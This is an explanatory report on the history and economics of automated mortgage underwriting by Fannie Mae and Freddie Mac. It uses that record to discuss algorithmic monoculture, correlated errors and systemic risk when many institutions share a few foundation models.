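# Automated Mortgage Underwriting and Its Lessons for Algorithmic Monoculture in AI

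## What are automated mortgage underwriting and algorithmic monoculture?

Automated mortgage underwriting is the use of software to judge whether a home loan application meets set standards. In the United States, the main systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that Congress created to buy mortgages from lenders. In 1995, Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter (DU) and Freddie Mac released Loan Prospector (LP), later renamed Loan Product Advisor. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) puts the two systems' combined share of new mortgages in 2023 at around two-thirds.

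Algorithmic monoculture is a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share important parts. Its opposite is polyculture, in which they use different algorithms. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a crop with no variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies it to the screening of people for jobs and loans. American mortgage lending has been close to a monoculture for about 25 years, so there is a record to study.

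### From application to sale

A mortgage starts when a borrower applies to a lender, which may be a bank, a credit union or a specialist mortgage company. The lender replies with a Loan Estimate, a standard form that sets out the costs and terms. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, advises borrowers to request Loan Estimates from at least three lenders. In the next step, underwriting, the lender examines the borrower's income, debts and credit history and the value of the property to decide whether the loan is an acceptable risk. If the lender approves the loan, the borrower receives a second form with near-final costs and goes to the closing. There, according to the CFPB, the borrower signs the papers, a closing agent pays the seller, and the mortgage and the change of ownership go to the county for recording.

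A mortgage typically takes thirty years to repay, but the lender often sells it. The usual buyers are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, known together as the government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs). They buy loans that meet their standards, pool them, and sell investors securities backed by the borrowers' payments. The GSEs do not lend to home buyers themselves, but lenders use the cash from selling their loans to make more, according to FHFA's *About Fannie Mae & Freddie Mac*, a short guide from the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates both companies. About 1,200 lenders delivered loans to Fannie Mae in 2025, and by that September the company owned or guaranteed roughly a quarter of all American single-family mortgage debt, according to Fannie Mae's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors.

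Lenders care about being able to sell their loans because selling gets their money back quickly. Otherwise, they must wait for the borrower to repay and bear the risk that the borrower won't. Lenders therefore tend to adopt the buyer's standards, which influence more than just the loans the GSEs buy. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan quote advice from 1995 that even lenders who don't intend to sell their loans should try to follow the GSEs' guidelines.

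If the borrower stops paying, the investors who hold the securities still get their money, because the GSEs guarantee it in exchange for a fee. Private mortgage insurers absorb some of the loss, as do investors who, since 2013, have accepted a share of the risk in return for interest. The rest stays with the GSEs "and thus the federal government", according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Transferring Credit Risk on Mortgages Guaranteed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac*. In that analysis, the risk transfers planned for 2018 covered only 11 per cent of the exposure on that year's new guarantees.

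The government bears the risk because it took control of both companies in September 2008, through a legal status called conservatorship, and still controls them. That will not change soon. Mueller (2026), in *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie*, reported in October that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address the companies' ownership in the next year or the year after.

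A lender remains partly responsible for a loan after selling it. If Fannie Mae finds that the loan broke its rules, it can require the lender to buy the loan back or cover the loss. Such demands are rare, amounting to 0.45 per cent of the loans that lenders delivered in the year to April 2025. But buying back a bad loan is expensive, and Fannie Mae waives some of this liability when the lender has used DU to validate the borrower's income, assets and employment. This gives lenders a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to use the shared system.

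### One household in numbers

Underwriters rely heavily on a few measures. A credit score is a number based on a person's borrowing history, and a higher score means the person is more likely to repay. Americans are most familiar with the FICO score. Of the ordinary home loans that Fannie Mae bought in 2025, 71 per cent by value went to borrowers who scored 740 or more, and under half of one per cent to borrowers below 620. The down payment is the part of the price that buyers pay from their own money. Lenders usually express it as the loan-to-value ratio, as Fannie Mae's *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report* (2026) does, so a borrower who puts down 5 per cent has a ratio of 95 per cent.

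An invented couple earns $108,000 a year before tax, or $9,000 a month, and has a credit score of 757. They want to buy a $440,000 house with $100,000 down, so they need to borrow $340,000, or 77 per cent of the home's value. At a fixed rate of 6.6 per cent over thirty years, the loan costs $2,171 a month. Property tax and insurance add $550, and they already pay $700 a month on a car and student loans, which brings their monthly payments to $3,421. The credit score, loan size, loan-to-value ratio and interest rate are close to the averages in Fannie Mae's report for 2025, and the rest is made up.

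CFPB's *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* defines the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) as monthly debt payments divided by gross monthly income. Mortgage underwriters count property tax and insurance as part of the housing payment. For this couple the ratio is 3,421 ÷ 9,000, or 38 per cent. The loan-to-income ratio (LTI), a cruder measure, is the loan divided by annual income, here 340,000 ÷ 108,000, or about 3.1.

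In the early 1990s the written guidelines typically required a DTI below 36 per cent, with some room for discretion. The couple's monthly debt payments are $181 over that limit. They could get under it by borrowing about $28,000 less, either with a bigger down payment or by buying a cheaper house. Because the cut-off limits how much people can borrow, a small change in it alters what they can bid for a home.

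Historical lending data from that period record the loan and the income but leave out other debts, so researchers often have to work with the LTI. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan worked out how the two ratios relate for a typical borrower in 1995, with a mortgage rate of 8 per cent, a 20 per cent down payment and average property tax and insurance:

DTI (in per cent) ≈ other debt payments as a percentage of income + 11 × LTI

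A loan of 2.5 times income uses up 27.5 points, a multiplier of 11. Other debts equal to 8.5 per cent of income, which is on the high side, bring the total to 36. The multiplier depends on interest rates and taxes. For the invented couple it is about 9.6, so they can borrow 3.1 times their income and be only slightly over the old limit.

### What the software takes in and returns

In manual underwriting, a person compares the application with written guidelines, such as those in Fannie Mae's Selling Guide. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the automated process in *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019). The lender enters information about the borrower and the property, and can import a credit report from a bureau such as Equifax, TransUnion or Experian. Fannie Mae's DU software analyses this information and produces a report, "DU Findings", on whether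 the loan is eligible for Fannie Mae to buy. Fannie Mae's staff write and update the code but take no other part in the process.

The inputs include the measures above and others such as the type of property, whether the borrower will live in it, and whether the loan is for a purchase or a refinancing. Software has the advantage of weighing them together. A scorecard, the core statistical model in such a system, combines an applicant's characteristics into one estimate of default risk, so a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. In LP's first years, approvals at a high DTI generally went to borrowers with strong credit, large down payments or substantial savings. The couple with the 38 per cent ratio might well have been approved.

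Early LP rated most conventional loans (those without government insurance) either "accept" or "caution". A loan rated "caution" could still qualify, but only after manual underwriting. Some lenders told trade publications that they ran every application through a system and had staff work through the ones it did not accept. Fannie Mae still buys manually underwritten loans, but now relatively few. Even among the loans it bought in 2025 without a DU assessment, most had gone through another automated system, such as Freddie Mac's.

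Johnson and Tzur-Ilan point out that automation let lenders apply an outside model at scale while its owner kept the algorithm secret. A lender can see what the system recommends but has no direct way to check why.

### What can go wrong when everyone shares

If five lenders each wrongly reject one in ten creditworthy applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated, a creditworthy applicant who applies to all five has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If all five follow the same algorithm, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's accuracy is the same in both cases, and no lender could detect the difference from its own files.

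Correlated errors are mistakes that several decision-makers or models tend to make on the same cases. Lenders' errors have never been unrelated, since human underwriters read the same documents and share the same training and habits. The question is how much more correlated a shared system makes them.

One consequence is outcome homogenisation, in which the same people receive the same result, often a bad one, from every decision-maker. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe applicants who are locked out of a market because the shared algorithm counts something in their application against them. The CFPB's advice to approach three lenders is still useful for comparing prices, but it offers less protection against a mistaken rejection if all three use DU. Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that sharing the most accurate algorithm available can lower the average quality of everyone's decisions.

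Mistaken approvals cause a different problem. If the shared system underestimates the risk of one kind of loan, lenders across the country make too many of those loans, the loans default in the same downturn, and the repossessed houses reach the market together. House prices fall, which reduces the value of the collateral behind other mortgages, including well-underwritten ones. This is an example of systemic risk, the risk that many institutions fail or act together, so that the harm exceeds the sum of separate failures. Mortgage lending has an extra source of systemic risk because so many lenders pass their loans to the same two guarantors.

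A shared system can still be better than the people it replaces. If it is more accurate, every lender makes fewer mistakes, and a correction to the system reaches all of them at once.

### Shared models, shared parts and plain agreement

It is easy to run together several situations that look alike from the outside.

Many institutions may use the same model, as Fannie Mae's lenders use Desktop Underwriter (DU). An error in DU's code can affect any of these lenders, and Fannie Mae can fix it for all of them with a single update. An applicant can avoid the error by finding a lender that uses a different system.

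Separate models may share a component. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac built their systems independently, but both rely on credit histories from the same few bureaus. If a bureau's file shows a debt that the borrower paid off years ago, switching from DU to LP may not help, and neither company can correct the file.

Models that share no supplier or part may also agree. In the early 1990s, as Johnson and Tzur-Ilan recount, the lender Countrywide developed an underwriting system by observing expert underwriters, while the insurer PMI had one based on statistics. If both had rejected an applicant with heavy debts and no savings, the obvious explanation would be that the loan was a bad idea. Two good models should agree on right answers, so the concern is that they agree on wrong ones more often than their separate error rates would produce by chance. This is also hard to fix, since there may be no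 common supplier to drop or part to replace.

These distinctions matter for artificial intelligence, where all of these situations can occur at once. A foundation model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a large AI model trained on broad data and used as the base for many products. A bank, a hospital and an employer may all be using the same one without knowing it.

The comparison between mortgage underwriting and AI is imperfect. DU is used for a narrow decision about one kind of contract, and Fannie Mae can see within a few years which borrowers paid. Lenders also use DU partly because Fannie Mae, which owns it, buys their loans. A hospital choosing an AI product has no such reason to conform. Still, few other industries have relied on so few systems for so many similar decisions for so long. How much can we learn from the mortgage industry about what to expect when many institutions rely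 on a few foundation models?

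## How did two systems come to judge most American mortgages?

Before 1990, American mortgage underwriters used what the trade called knockout rules, each of which set a maximum for one measure. Besides the 36 per cent limit on the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), lenders normally capped the housing payment alone at 28 per cent of gross income. The decision was easy if an application cleared every limit. When an applicant failed one test but looked good on another, underwriters relied on experience, according to *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019). They had to judge, for example, whether a big down payment or a spotless credit history could make up for a high DTI.

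Underwriters could learn little from experience because mortgage defaults are rare. Suppose an underwriter approves 500 loans a year and one in a hundred defaults. Those five defaults emerge over several years, often after the lender has sold the loan. If the underwriter grades applicants as good, middling or poor on just four measures (down payment, credit history, DTI and savings), there are 81 possible combinations, and five defaults a year are far too few to show which ones are risky. The underwriter also never finds out which rejected applicants would have repaid.

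### Copying the experts or counting the defaults

Lenders first wanted underwriting software to help them handle refinancing booms. When interest rates fall, homeowners rush to refinance, and lenders need far more underwriters than they will a year later. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, ran short of qualified staff in one of these booms. In 1991 it began building the Countrywide Loan Underwriting Expert System (CLUES), which went into use in 1993. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan note that the main goal was to process more loans per employee, and that Countrywide did not set out to change its lending standards.

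CLUES was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from the practice of human specialists. At the time, this approach was called artificial intelligence. The engineers struggled to write the rules down because underwriters did not follow a fixed series of steps. The developers described underwriting as "an art that is taught from one generation of underwriters to the next". A program built this way is faster and more consistent than the people it copies, but it reproduces their misconceptions about risk. By 1995 people in the industry had serious doubts about the accuracy of such systems, and Foote and colleagues call the approach a dead end.

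The insurer PMI took the other route and used statistics. Mortgage insurers pay out when borrowers default, so they had a strong interest in measuring the risk. PMI had been working since the 1980s on Automated Underwriting Risk Analysis (AURA), which gave each loan a risk score from 1 to 100. Lenders only began to take this kind of scoring seriously when Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae released their own systems in 1995, according to *The Single-Family Mortgage Industry in the Internet Era* (Pafenberg, 2004), a study published by the two companies' regulator at the time.

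The two systems started out with different methods. Freddie Mac was ahead in analysing how loans performed, and it built Loan Prospector (LP) on statistical rules from the start. Early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter (DU) mostly automated the company's existing manual guidelines, but DU changed quickly, with at least two major releases a year. *Desktop Underwriter*, a 1997 paper by McDonald, Pepe and colleagues, who built the system, describes it as an expert system that applied "both heuristics and statistics". Johnson and Tzur-Ilan report that, around the same time, DU began to apply rules very similar to LP's. From then on, lenders got much the same approach to risk from either system.

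### How a scorecard works

To build a statistical scorecard, a modeller collects the records of many past loans, including which ones defaulted, and looks for the weights that best predict default. In its simplest form this is a linear regression:

risk of default ≈ a + b₁ × loan-to-value ratio + b₂ × credit score + b₃ × DTI + …

The data determine the weights. The weight on the credit score, for instance, is negative because people with higher scores default less. Multiplying the weights by a constant and rounding them turns the equation into points that anyone can add up.

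The invented couple from the previous section have a credit score of 757 and a loan for 77 per cent of the house's value. Another $900 a month in debt payments would raise their DTI from 38 to 48 per cent, far beyond the old limit. The scorecard below, also invented, adds points for risk and accepts any loan with a total of 10 or less.

| | The couple | Average credit, 10% down | Weak credit, 5% down |
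|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 77%: −10 | 90%: 0 | 95%: +10 |
| Credit score | 757: −15 | 700: 0 | 630: +15 |
| DTI | 48%: +16 | 48%: +16 | 34%: 0 |
| Total | −9 | 16 | 25 |
| Result | Accept | Caution | Caution |

Only the applicant with weak credit would have passed a 36 per cent DTI cutoff, and that applicant has the worst total. The applicant in the middle column has the same DTI as the couple but nothing to offset it.

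Freddie Mac's real scorecards were more detailed, but one of them, the Gold Measure Worksheet, fitted on a single page. Underwriters used it to add up "risk units" for loans in a programme aimed at lower-income borrowers, and a loan with 15 or fewer met the company's standards. A credit score above 790 took off 16 units and a score of 640 added 17. A debt-to-income ratio above 50.5 per cent added 30, and one below 32.6 per cent added none.

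Foote and colleagues ran hypothetical loans through the worksheet. A borrower with 10 per cent down, a DTI above 50.5 per cent and a top credit score totalled 14 units and passed. A borrower with the same down payment, a low DTI and a credit score of 640 totalled 17, which was too many to pass. Even a borrower with almost no down payment, an adjustable interest rate and a DTI of 50.5 per cent narrowly passed at 15, because of a top credit score and five months of savings.

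They take this as evidence that the worksheet gave DTI little importance. That seems a bit strong, because thirty units is twice the allowance. A borrower with a very high DTI and ordinary credit had little chance of approval. The real change was that a high DTI alone no longer ruled a borrower out.

### Why the debt-to-income ratio lost weight

In 1996 Peter Mahoney and Peter Zorn published an article promoting automated underwriting. It opened with the case of Louise Beyler from Gainesville, Georgia, who was self-employed, earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a house for $105,500. The mortgage payments would take nearly 45 per cent of her income. Many lenders would have turned her down, but with automated underwriting she was approved in three days.

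The statistical case for letting a large down payment and a good credit score offset a high debt-to-income ratio (DTI) rests on why people default. Borrowers typically default when they owe more than the house is worth and something such as a job loss or an illness also cuts into their income. A borrower who loses a job but has plenty of equity can sell the house and repay the loan, and one who owes more than the house is worth but still has a salary usually keeps paying. A large down payment makes the first problem less likely, and a good credit score is a sign that the borrower can cope with the second. The DTI on the day of the application has much less to do with either, since a household that loses all its income has an infinite DTI whether it started at 30 per cent or 45.

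The data available in the 1990s fitted this account. Freddie Mac's modellers found that borrowers with credit scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to go into foreclosure as those above 660. In 1996 Federal Reserve researchers summarised existing work as showing that, once other factors were taken into account, DTI was "at best, only weakly related to the likelihood of default". Foote and colleagues point out that a 1970 study of 13,000 loans had already found the effect to be small.

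But those loans came from lenders who enforced DTI limits. Underwriters had often approved borrowers above the limit because they saw some other strength, and the data would not have recorded every such strength. So the records held little evidence on how ordinary borrowers would manage with very high ratios. DTI can appear to matter little among loans that cautious people have already screened, and a statistical model based on those loans can be wrong about what happens when the screening stops.

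Freddie Mac soon loosened its limits on debt-to-income (DTI) ratios. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan cite a 1996 report of LP accepting ratios as high as 72 per cent. At first such approvals went mainly to borrowers with offsetting strengths, but by 1999 both companies seem to have allowed high ratios much more widely. Economists are still measuring the effects on loan sizes and house prices. In mid-2000, after complaints about secrecy, the companies disclosed some of what their systems considered. DTI was one of LP's 14 factors, but the three most important were the borrower's equity, the type of loan and the credit scores. A press account of DU listed ten factors. The nearest to DTI was "payment shock", the jump from the borrower's current housing costs to the new ones, which came last.

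### From pilots to most of the market

Lenders adopted automated underwriting slowly at first. Freddie Mac began its LP pilot in early 1994, and Fannie Mae followed a similar timetable. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reports that LP processed 40,000 loans in 1995, the year of its general release, and that by 2003 it processed that many every day. In the first half of 1997, lenders were still putting less than a quarter of eligible loans through either system.

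Cost was one reason. In November 1995 an LP approval cost about $400, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender told a trade magazine that after all the fees, LP did not seem to save money. The systems also connected poorly with lenders' existing software.

The refinancing boom of 1998 gave lenders a stronger reason to adopt automated underwriting, because it let them handle the surge in applications without hiring many temporary underwriters. By Pafenberg's figures, 59 per cent of the loans Fannie Mae bought in 1999 had first gone through DU. Reported use of the two systems levelled off at just over 60 per cent in 2001, although Freddie Mac had expected LP to settle at 80 to 85 per cent. Part of the shortfall arose because both companies agreed to buy loans that some large lenders had assessed with other systems.

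The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures loans to borrowers with small down payments and lower credit scores, has its own scorecard, TOTAL. It considers factors similar to those in DU and LP. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) examined applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard thirty-year fixed-rate loans, excluding very large ones. Nearly 90 per cent had gone through DU, LP or TOTAL, with DU the most common.

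The available figures measure different things, so they do not form a single trend:

| Period | Share | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | Under 25% | Eligible loans processed by DU or LP | Johnson and Tzur-Ilan |
| 2001 | Just over 60% | Use of DU and LP, as their owners reported it | Johnson and Tzur-Ilan |
| 2002 | About 75% | New mortgages assessed by any automated system | Pafenberg |
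| 2018–19 | Nearly 90% | Standard applications run through DU, LP or TOTAL | Bhutta and colleagues |
| 2023 | About 67% | New mortgages underwritten with DU or LP | Johnson and Tzur-Ilan |

The 2018–19 figure is higher than the 2023 figure partly because it includes the FHA's scorecard and leaves out very large and unusual loans. Today almost all lenders use automated underwriting somewhere in their business, according to *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024).

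### Why rivals could not catch up

CLUES and AURA came before DU and LP, and CLUES belonged to Countrywide, a very large lender. But by 2002 only 13 per cent of lenders' systems included CLUES, compared with 69 per cent for DU and 73 per cent for LP.

The main reason was that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were the buyers. When their rules were published guidelines, any software company could write a program to apply them. But LP's statistical rules were secret. A rival program could still check an application against the old manual, but a lender needed LP to find out whether Freddie Mac would buy a loan with a DTI of 50 per cent. Loosening the rules and keeping them secret therefore had a commercial benefit, because lenders most needed the new system for loans that the old guidelines would have ruled out.

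Neither company would accept the other's decisions. To find out which would take a loan on better terms, a lender had to run it through both systems and pay both sets of fees. Most lenders chose the system of the company they already sold to. Fleet Mortgage, which sold about 60 per cent of its business to Fannie Mae, chose DU first. "It is impractical for us to have two AU systems", its representative explained. Once a lender had installed the software and trained its staff, switching to the other buyer became more expensive. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan argue that these costs helped keep lenders with one company or the other for years.

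This barrier seems to have weakened over time. Pafenberg's figures for 2002, 69 and 73 per cent, add up to 142, so at least 42 per cent of lenders must have had both systems by then. But the two systems' rules had become so similar that having both gave lenders little variety.

The systems also spread to loans that neither company would buy. In the 1980s, according to Pafenberg, savings banks badly needed to be able to sell their mortgages, and lenders began following the two companies' guidelines even on loans they meant to keep. An "accept" from DU or LP later became a convenient sign of a good-quality loan. In Bhutta and colleagues' data for 2018 and 2019, lenders had run 77 per cent of the loans they kept on their own books through an automated system.

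For *Exploring interorganizational systems at the industry level of analysis*, Steinfield, Markus and Wigand (2005) interviewed people across the mortgage business and attended two industry meetings. They describe thousands of brokers, lenders, insurers and appraisers facing a highly concentrated group of buyers. Different firms might enter the same application data as many as seven times, and the industry used up to 30,000 different forms. In response, the industry set up a standards body where competitors negotiated common data formats.

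Two companies wrote the underwriting rules, and everyone who wanted to sell mortgages to them followed those rules. This was much faster than negotiating the rules in a committee, but it gave lenders little say in them.

*From New Deal Institutions to Capital Markets* (Martha Poon, 2009) argues that one component of these systems, the FICO credit score, did not spread through an ordinary free market. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac decided in the mid-1990s to build the score into automated underwriting, and the rest of the industry then gradually adopted it, including lenders that specialised in riskier borrowers.

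Manual underwriting changed too. In July 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders recommending a basic review for borrowers who scored above 660, a fuller one for those between 620 and 660, and particular caution below 620. Within a few months Fannie Mae was recommending the same cutoffs. Even a lender that refused to buy underwriting software could therefore end up sorting applicants by the same score and thresholds as other lenders.

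Many lenders still welcomed the systems. A founder of a mortgage software company told American Banker, in *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors*, that the systems gave small firms tools that large firms had long had. A broker in Kansas described getting an evaluation four minutes after sending an application.

### What the statistics got right

Sometime after 1994, Freddie Mac bought about 1,000 loans from a major lender under its programme for lower-income borrowers. Freddie Mac's quality inspectors found that the loans looked riskier than its guidelines allowed. Staff spent a few hours scoring 700 of them on the one-page worksheet and concluded that about half were good enough to buy. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000 and also approved about half, but a substantially different half.

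Freddie Mac then tracked the loans to see whether the worksheet or the underwriters had judged them better. Over the first three years, loans that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed, and they were nine times as likely to fall 30 days behind. Loans the underwriters had rejected performed almost exactly like those they had approved. John Straka, who described the test in 2000, wrote that the underwriters' ratings were "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

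Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002), in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending*, used the same group of loans to test LP itself. They applied the 1995 and 2000 versions to the original applications and checked which borrowers later fell 90 days behind. Foote and colleagues also report the results. In the table, a value of 1.00 represents the delinquency rate of the whole sample.

| | Share of loans accepted | Delinquency rate of accepted loans |
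|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.6% | 1.04 |
| LP, 1995 version | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| LP, 2000 version | 87.4% | 0.70 |

Where the 1995 version and the underwriters disagreed, the system better predicted which loans would go bad. Loans that it accepted and the underwriters had rejected made up 21 per cent of the sample, and they went bad at about a fifth of the average rate. Another 27.5 per cent were loans that it rejected and the underwriters had accepted, and these went bad at 1.75 times the average rate.

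By 2000 Freddie Mac had chosen to use the extra accuracy to approve more people. Multiplying each share of loans accepted by its delinquency rate shows that the loans the 1995 version of LP accepted accounted for only about 9 per cent of all delinquencies in the sample. The figure was about 61 per cent for the 2000 version and 54 per cent for the human underwriters. The 2000 version therefore accepted slightly more bad loans than the underwriters did, and many more good ones. Much of the 1995 version's safety margin had gone, though the trade-off still looks excellent compared with the underwriters' results.

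Gates and colleagues found the same expansion in a much larger group. They ran the applications LP received in 2002 through its successive versions. The 1995 version would have accepted about 52 per cent of those from low- and moderate-income households, and the 2002 version accepted 83 per cent. On this evidence, automation widened access for such borrowers, although Senator Carol Moseley Braun and others had worried in 1995 that it would shut them out.

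This research has several limitations. Freddie Mac owned LP, and its staff carried out much of the work. The 1,000 loans came from one lender and one programme, and an underwriter had approved every one of them, so the test did not cover applicants whom lenders had turned away. Freddie Mac also finished the 2000 version years after the loans were made, with far more data on defaults than any underwriter could have had in 1994. House prices did not collapse nationally during the loans' first years. Still, the gap between the 1995 version and the underwriters is too wide for these limitations to explain easily, and human judgment added almost nothing on loans like these.

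### Racial gaps in the software and in lenders' decisions

In the early 1990s, a well-known study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston found that lenders rejected Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than similar white applicants. Software that was not given an applicant's race seemed an obvious remedy. Critics replied that a model trained on historical data would perpetuate past inequalities, and that the data might include too few borrowers from neglected groups.

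Since 2018 lenders have had to give the government credit scores, DTIs, loan-to-value ratios and the automated system's recommendation. Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these records for nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. For each application, they compared what DU, LP or TOTAL had recommended with what the lender then did, since the recommendation does not bind the lender.

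Lenders rejected 18 per cent of Black applicants and 8 per cent of white applicants, a gap of about 9 points before rounding. The systems do not consider race or neighbourhood, but if every lender had followed their recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 points. The immediate reason is that Black applicants had credit scores about 40 points lower on average, along with higher DTIs and smaller down payments.

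Lenders do not follow the software to the letter, however, and for every group they rejected more applicants than it did. Many apply stricter standards of their own, known in the trade as overlays. The researchers therefore compared applicants who had received the same recommendation, and then applicants who also matched on credit score, DTI, loan-to-value ratio, income and other details:

| Gap in lenders' rejections compared with white applicants | Black | Hispanic |
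|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same automated recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Same recommendation and similar finances | 2 points | 1 point |

If the adjustments are right, discrimination by lenders at this stage could explain at most the figure in the last row, which is far below the 8 points of the early 1990s. Even this may be too high. After the same financial adjustments, Black applicants were still 1.5 points less likely to get a favourable recommendation from systems that were not given their race. The software must have been using information missing from the government's records, such as savings, and lenders could have been using it too.

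To test this, the researchers compared the 100 largest lenders. The lenders that were strictest with white applicants also had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, while the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. The stricter lenders' loans also performed better than expected, which suggests that those lenders were detecting real risks. The pattern does not rule out prejudice, since a strict lender might also be biased.

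Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair-lending law for the fall from 8 points to 2, and their data do not show how much underwriting software contributed. They looked only at whether lenders treated similar applicants differently. If discrimination in the job market lowers someone's income or credit score, the software counts the result as ordinary risk.

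## How did looser lending rules spread, and did they raise house prices?

A looser limit on the debt-to-income ratio (DTI) lets a household bid more for a home. The household gets a better house if it is the only one with the looser limit, but when everyone bidding on the same houses has it, some of the extra money may push up prices instead.

The looser rules spread with the software. They reached the first users of Loan Prospector (LP) in 1994 and 1995, users of Desktop Underwriter (DU) around 1997, and many more lenders in the refinancing boom of 1998. Some large lenders kept their own software, but by 1999 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were buying high-DTI loans from them too.

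It is hard to tell from national figures whether this raised house prices, because interest rates, incomes and housing policy were also changing in the 1990s. Lenders also tend to relax their standards when they expect prices to rise, so looser lending can be a result of a boom as well as a cause. To separate the two, researchers need a change in lending rules that was unrelated to the state of the housing market.

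### Lenders that got the software without the new rules

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found such a change in the difference between the two systems. They took the names of nine lenders using LP and seventeen using DU from a news article and a press release of early 1995, and matched them to government lending records. Both groups automated at about the same time, but only the LP lenders got new rules, because early DU mostly applied Fannie Mae's old ones. The DU lenders therefore give an idea of what would have happened at the LP lenders if they had automated without loosening their rules.

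The evidence suggests that lenders mostly picked the system of the company they already sold loans to. If adventurous lenders had instead picked LP because it was looser, the comparison would be misleading. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan tested eight lender characteristics, including the size of loans relative to income and the share of lower-income borrowers. Only the share of loans a lender had sold to Freddie Mac predicted which system it chose. A lender's sales contacts in 1992 have no obvious connection with what its borrowers would want in 1995, so the study can treat the choice as close to accidental.

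With fewer than thirty lenders, this test could have missed a moderate difference between the groups. As a check, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan used each lender's 1992 sales to predict which system it would choose, and the results hardly changed when they estimated the effects from the predicted choice alone.

### Bigger loans at every income level

The credit study covers about 675,000 loans that people took out between 1992 and 1996 to buy a home to live in. It stops in 1996 because DU's rules changed soon afterwards. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared loans that LP and DU lenders made in the same ZIP code and year to borrowers in the same quarter of the income distribution. They also matched by who bought the loans. Their difference-in-differences estimate is the change at LP lenders minus the change at DU lenders. A local boom should affect both groups and so cancel out.

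The main measure is the share of loans larger than 2.5 times the borrower's income, a threshold that stands in for the old 36 per cent DTI limit. This share started at 22 per cent and rose by about 2 percentage points more at LP lenders than at DU lenders. The average loan started at about twice the borrower's income and grew by 5 per cent of income more at LP lenders. Both effects were largest in 1996, at 2.6 percentage points and 6.6 per cent of income.

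The new rules should have had little effect on loans with government insurance or loans sold to Fannie Mae, since other underwriting rules still constrained them. This gives a useful test, because a lender that had simply become more aggressive would probably have made bigger loans of every kind:

| Home-purchase loans | Extra rise at LP lenders in the share above 2.5 times income |
|---|---|
| All | 1.9 points |
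| Loans the new rules could affect | 5.1 points |
| Government-backed loans and loans sold to Fannie Mae | −0.1 points |

The whole increase came from loans that the new rules could affect, which is strong evidence that the rules caused it.

The 1995 version of LP was slightly stricter overall than human underwriters, but it could still have this effect because it let borrowers with excellent credit take out much larger loans than before.

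Borrowers at all income levels took out larger loans, and Johnson and Tzur-Ilan found no significant difference between income groups. One reason may be that richer households buy more expensive homes, so they can reach a DTI limit too. But the estimates for separate income groups are imprecise, and the effect on the poorest quarter of borrowers could plausibly have been anywhere from almost 6 points smaller to 3 points larger than the effect on the richest quarter. This matters because the dispute over house prices depends partly on who benefited from the new rules.

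### Why the speed mattered less

Automation was supposed to save time, and faster approvals alone might have affected the housing market. To measure the time saved, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared each early adopter with three similar lenders that had not adopted either system. Home-purchase loans closed 3.6 days sooner at LP lenders and 3.0 days sooner at DU lenders. Rejections came 11 days sooner at LP lenders and 6 days sooner at DU lenders.

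The effect on closing times was small because underwriting is only one of the steps before a sale. Foote and colleagues found that processing times fell sharply between 1995 and 1998 for refinancings but not for home-purchase loans. Buyers and sellers often choose a closing date to suit their moving plans, so a quicker decision from the lender makes little difference.

Since lenders in both groups saved about the same amount of time, speed cannot explain why LP lenders' loans grew faster.

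### House prices where LP lenders were strong

The early LP lenders did more business in some places than others. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan calculated these lenders' share of 1993 mortgages in about 6,400 ZIP codes and then followed house prices. They held constant the combined share of early LP and DU lenders, so they compared places with similar amounts of early automation but a different mix of systems. They also adjusted for household income, how easily builders could add housing, and several other local characteristics.

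By 1996, house prices had risen by about 1.8 per cent more in ZIP codes where the LP lenders' share was 4.4 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher. Before lenders started using LP, prices in ZIP codes with higher and lower shares had moved together.

Johnson and Tzur-Ilan also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. They repeated the analysis on lenders that resembled the early adopters but used neither system, treating them as if they had adopted LP. If Freddie Mac's business partners had happened to work in places that were about to boom, these lenders should also have been linked to rising prices.

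| Market share being tested | Effect on prices by 1996 of one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Early LP lenders | 1.76% |
| Early LP lenders, with system choice predicted from 1992 sales | 1.82% |
| Early LP lenders, compared with similar lenders using neither system | 1.49% |
| Early DU lenders, compared with similar lenders using neither system | −0.64% (not significant) |
| Placebo: lenders resembling the LP adopters | −0.07% (not significant) |
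| Placebo: similar lenders that sold mainly to Freddie Mac | −0.05% (not significant) |

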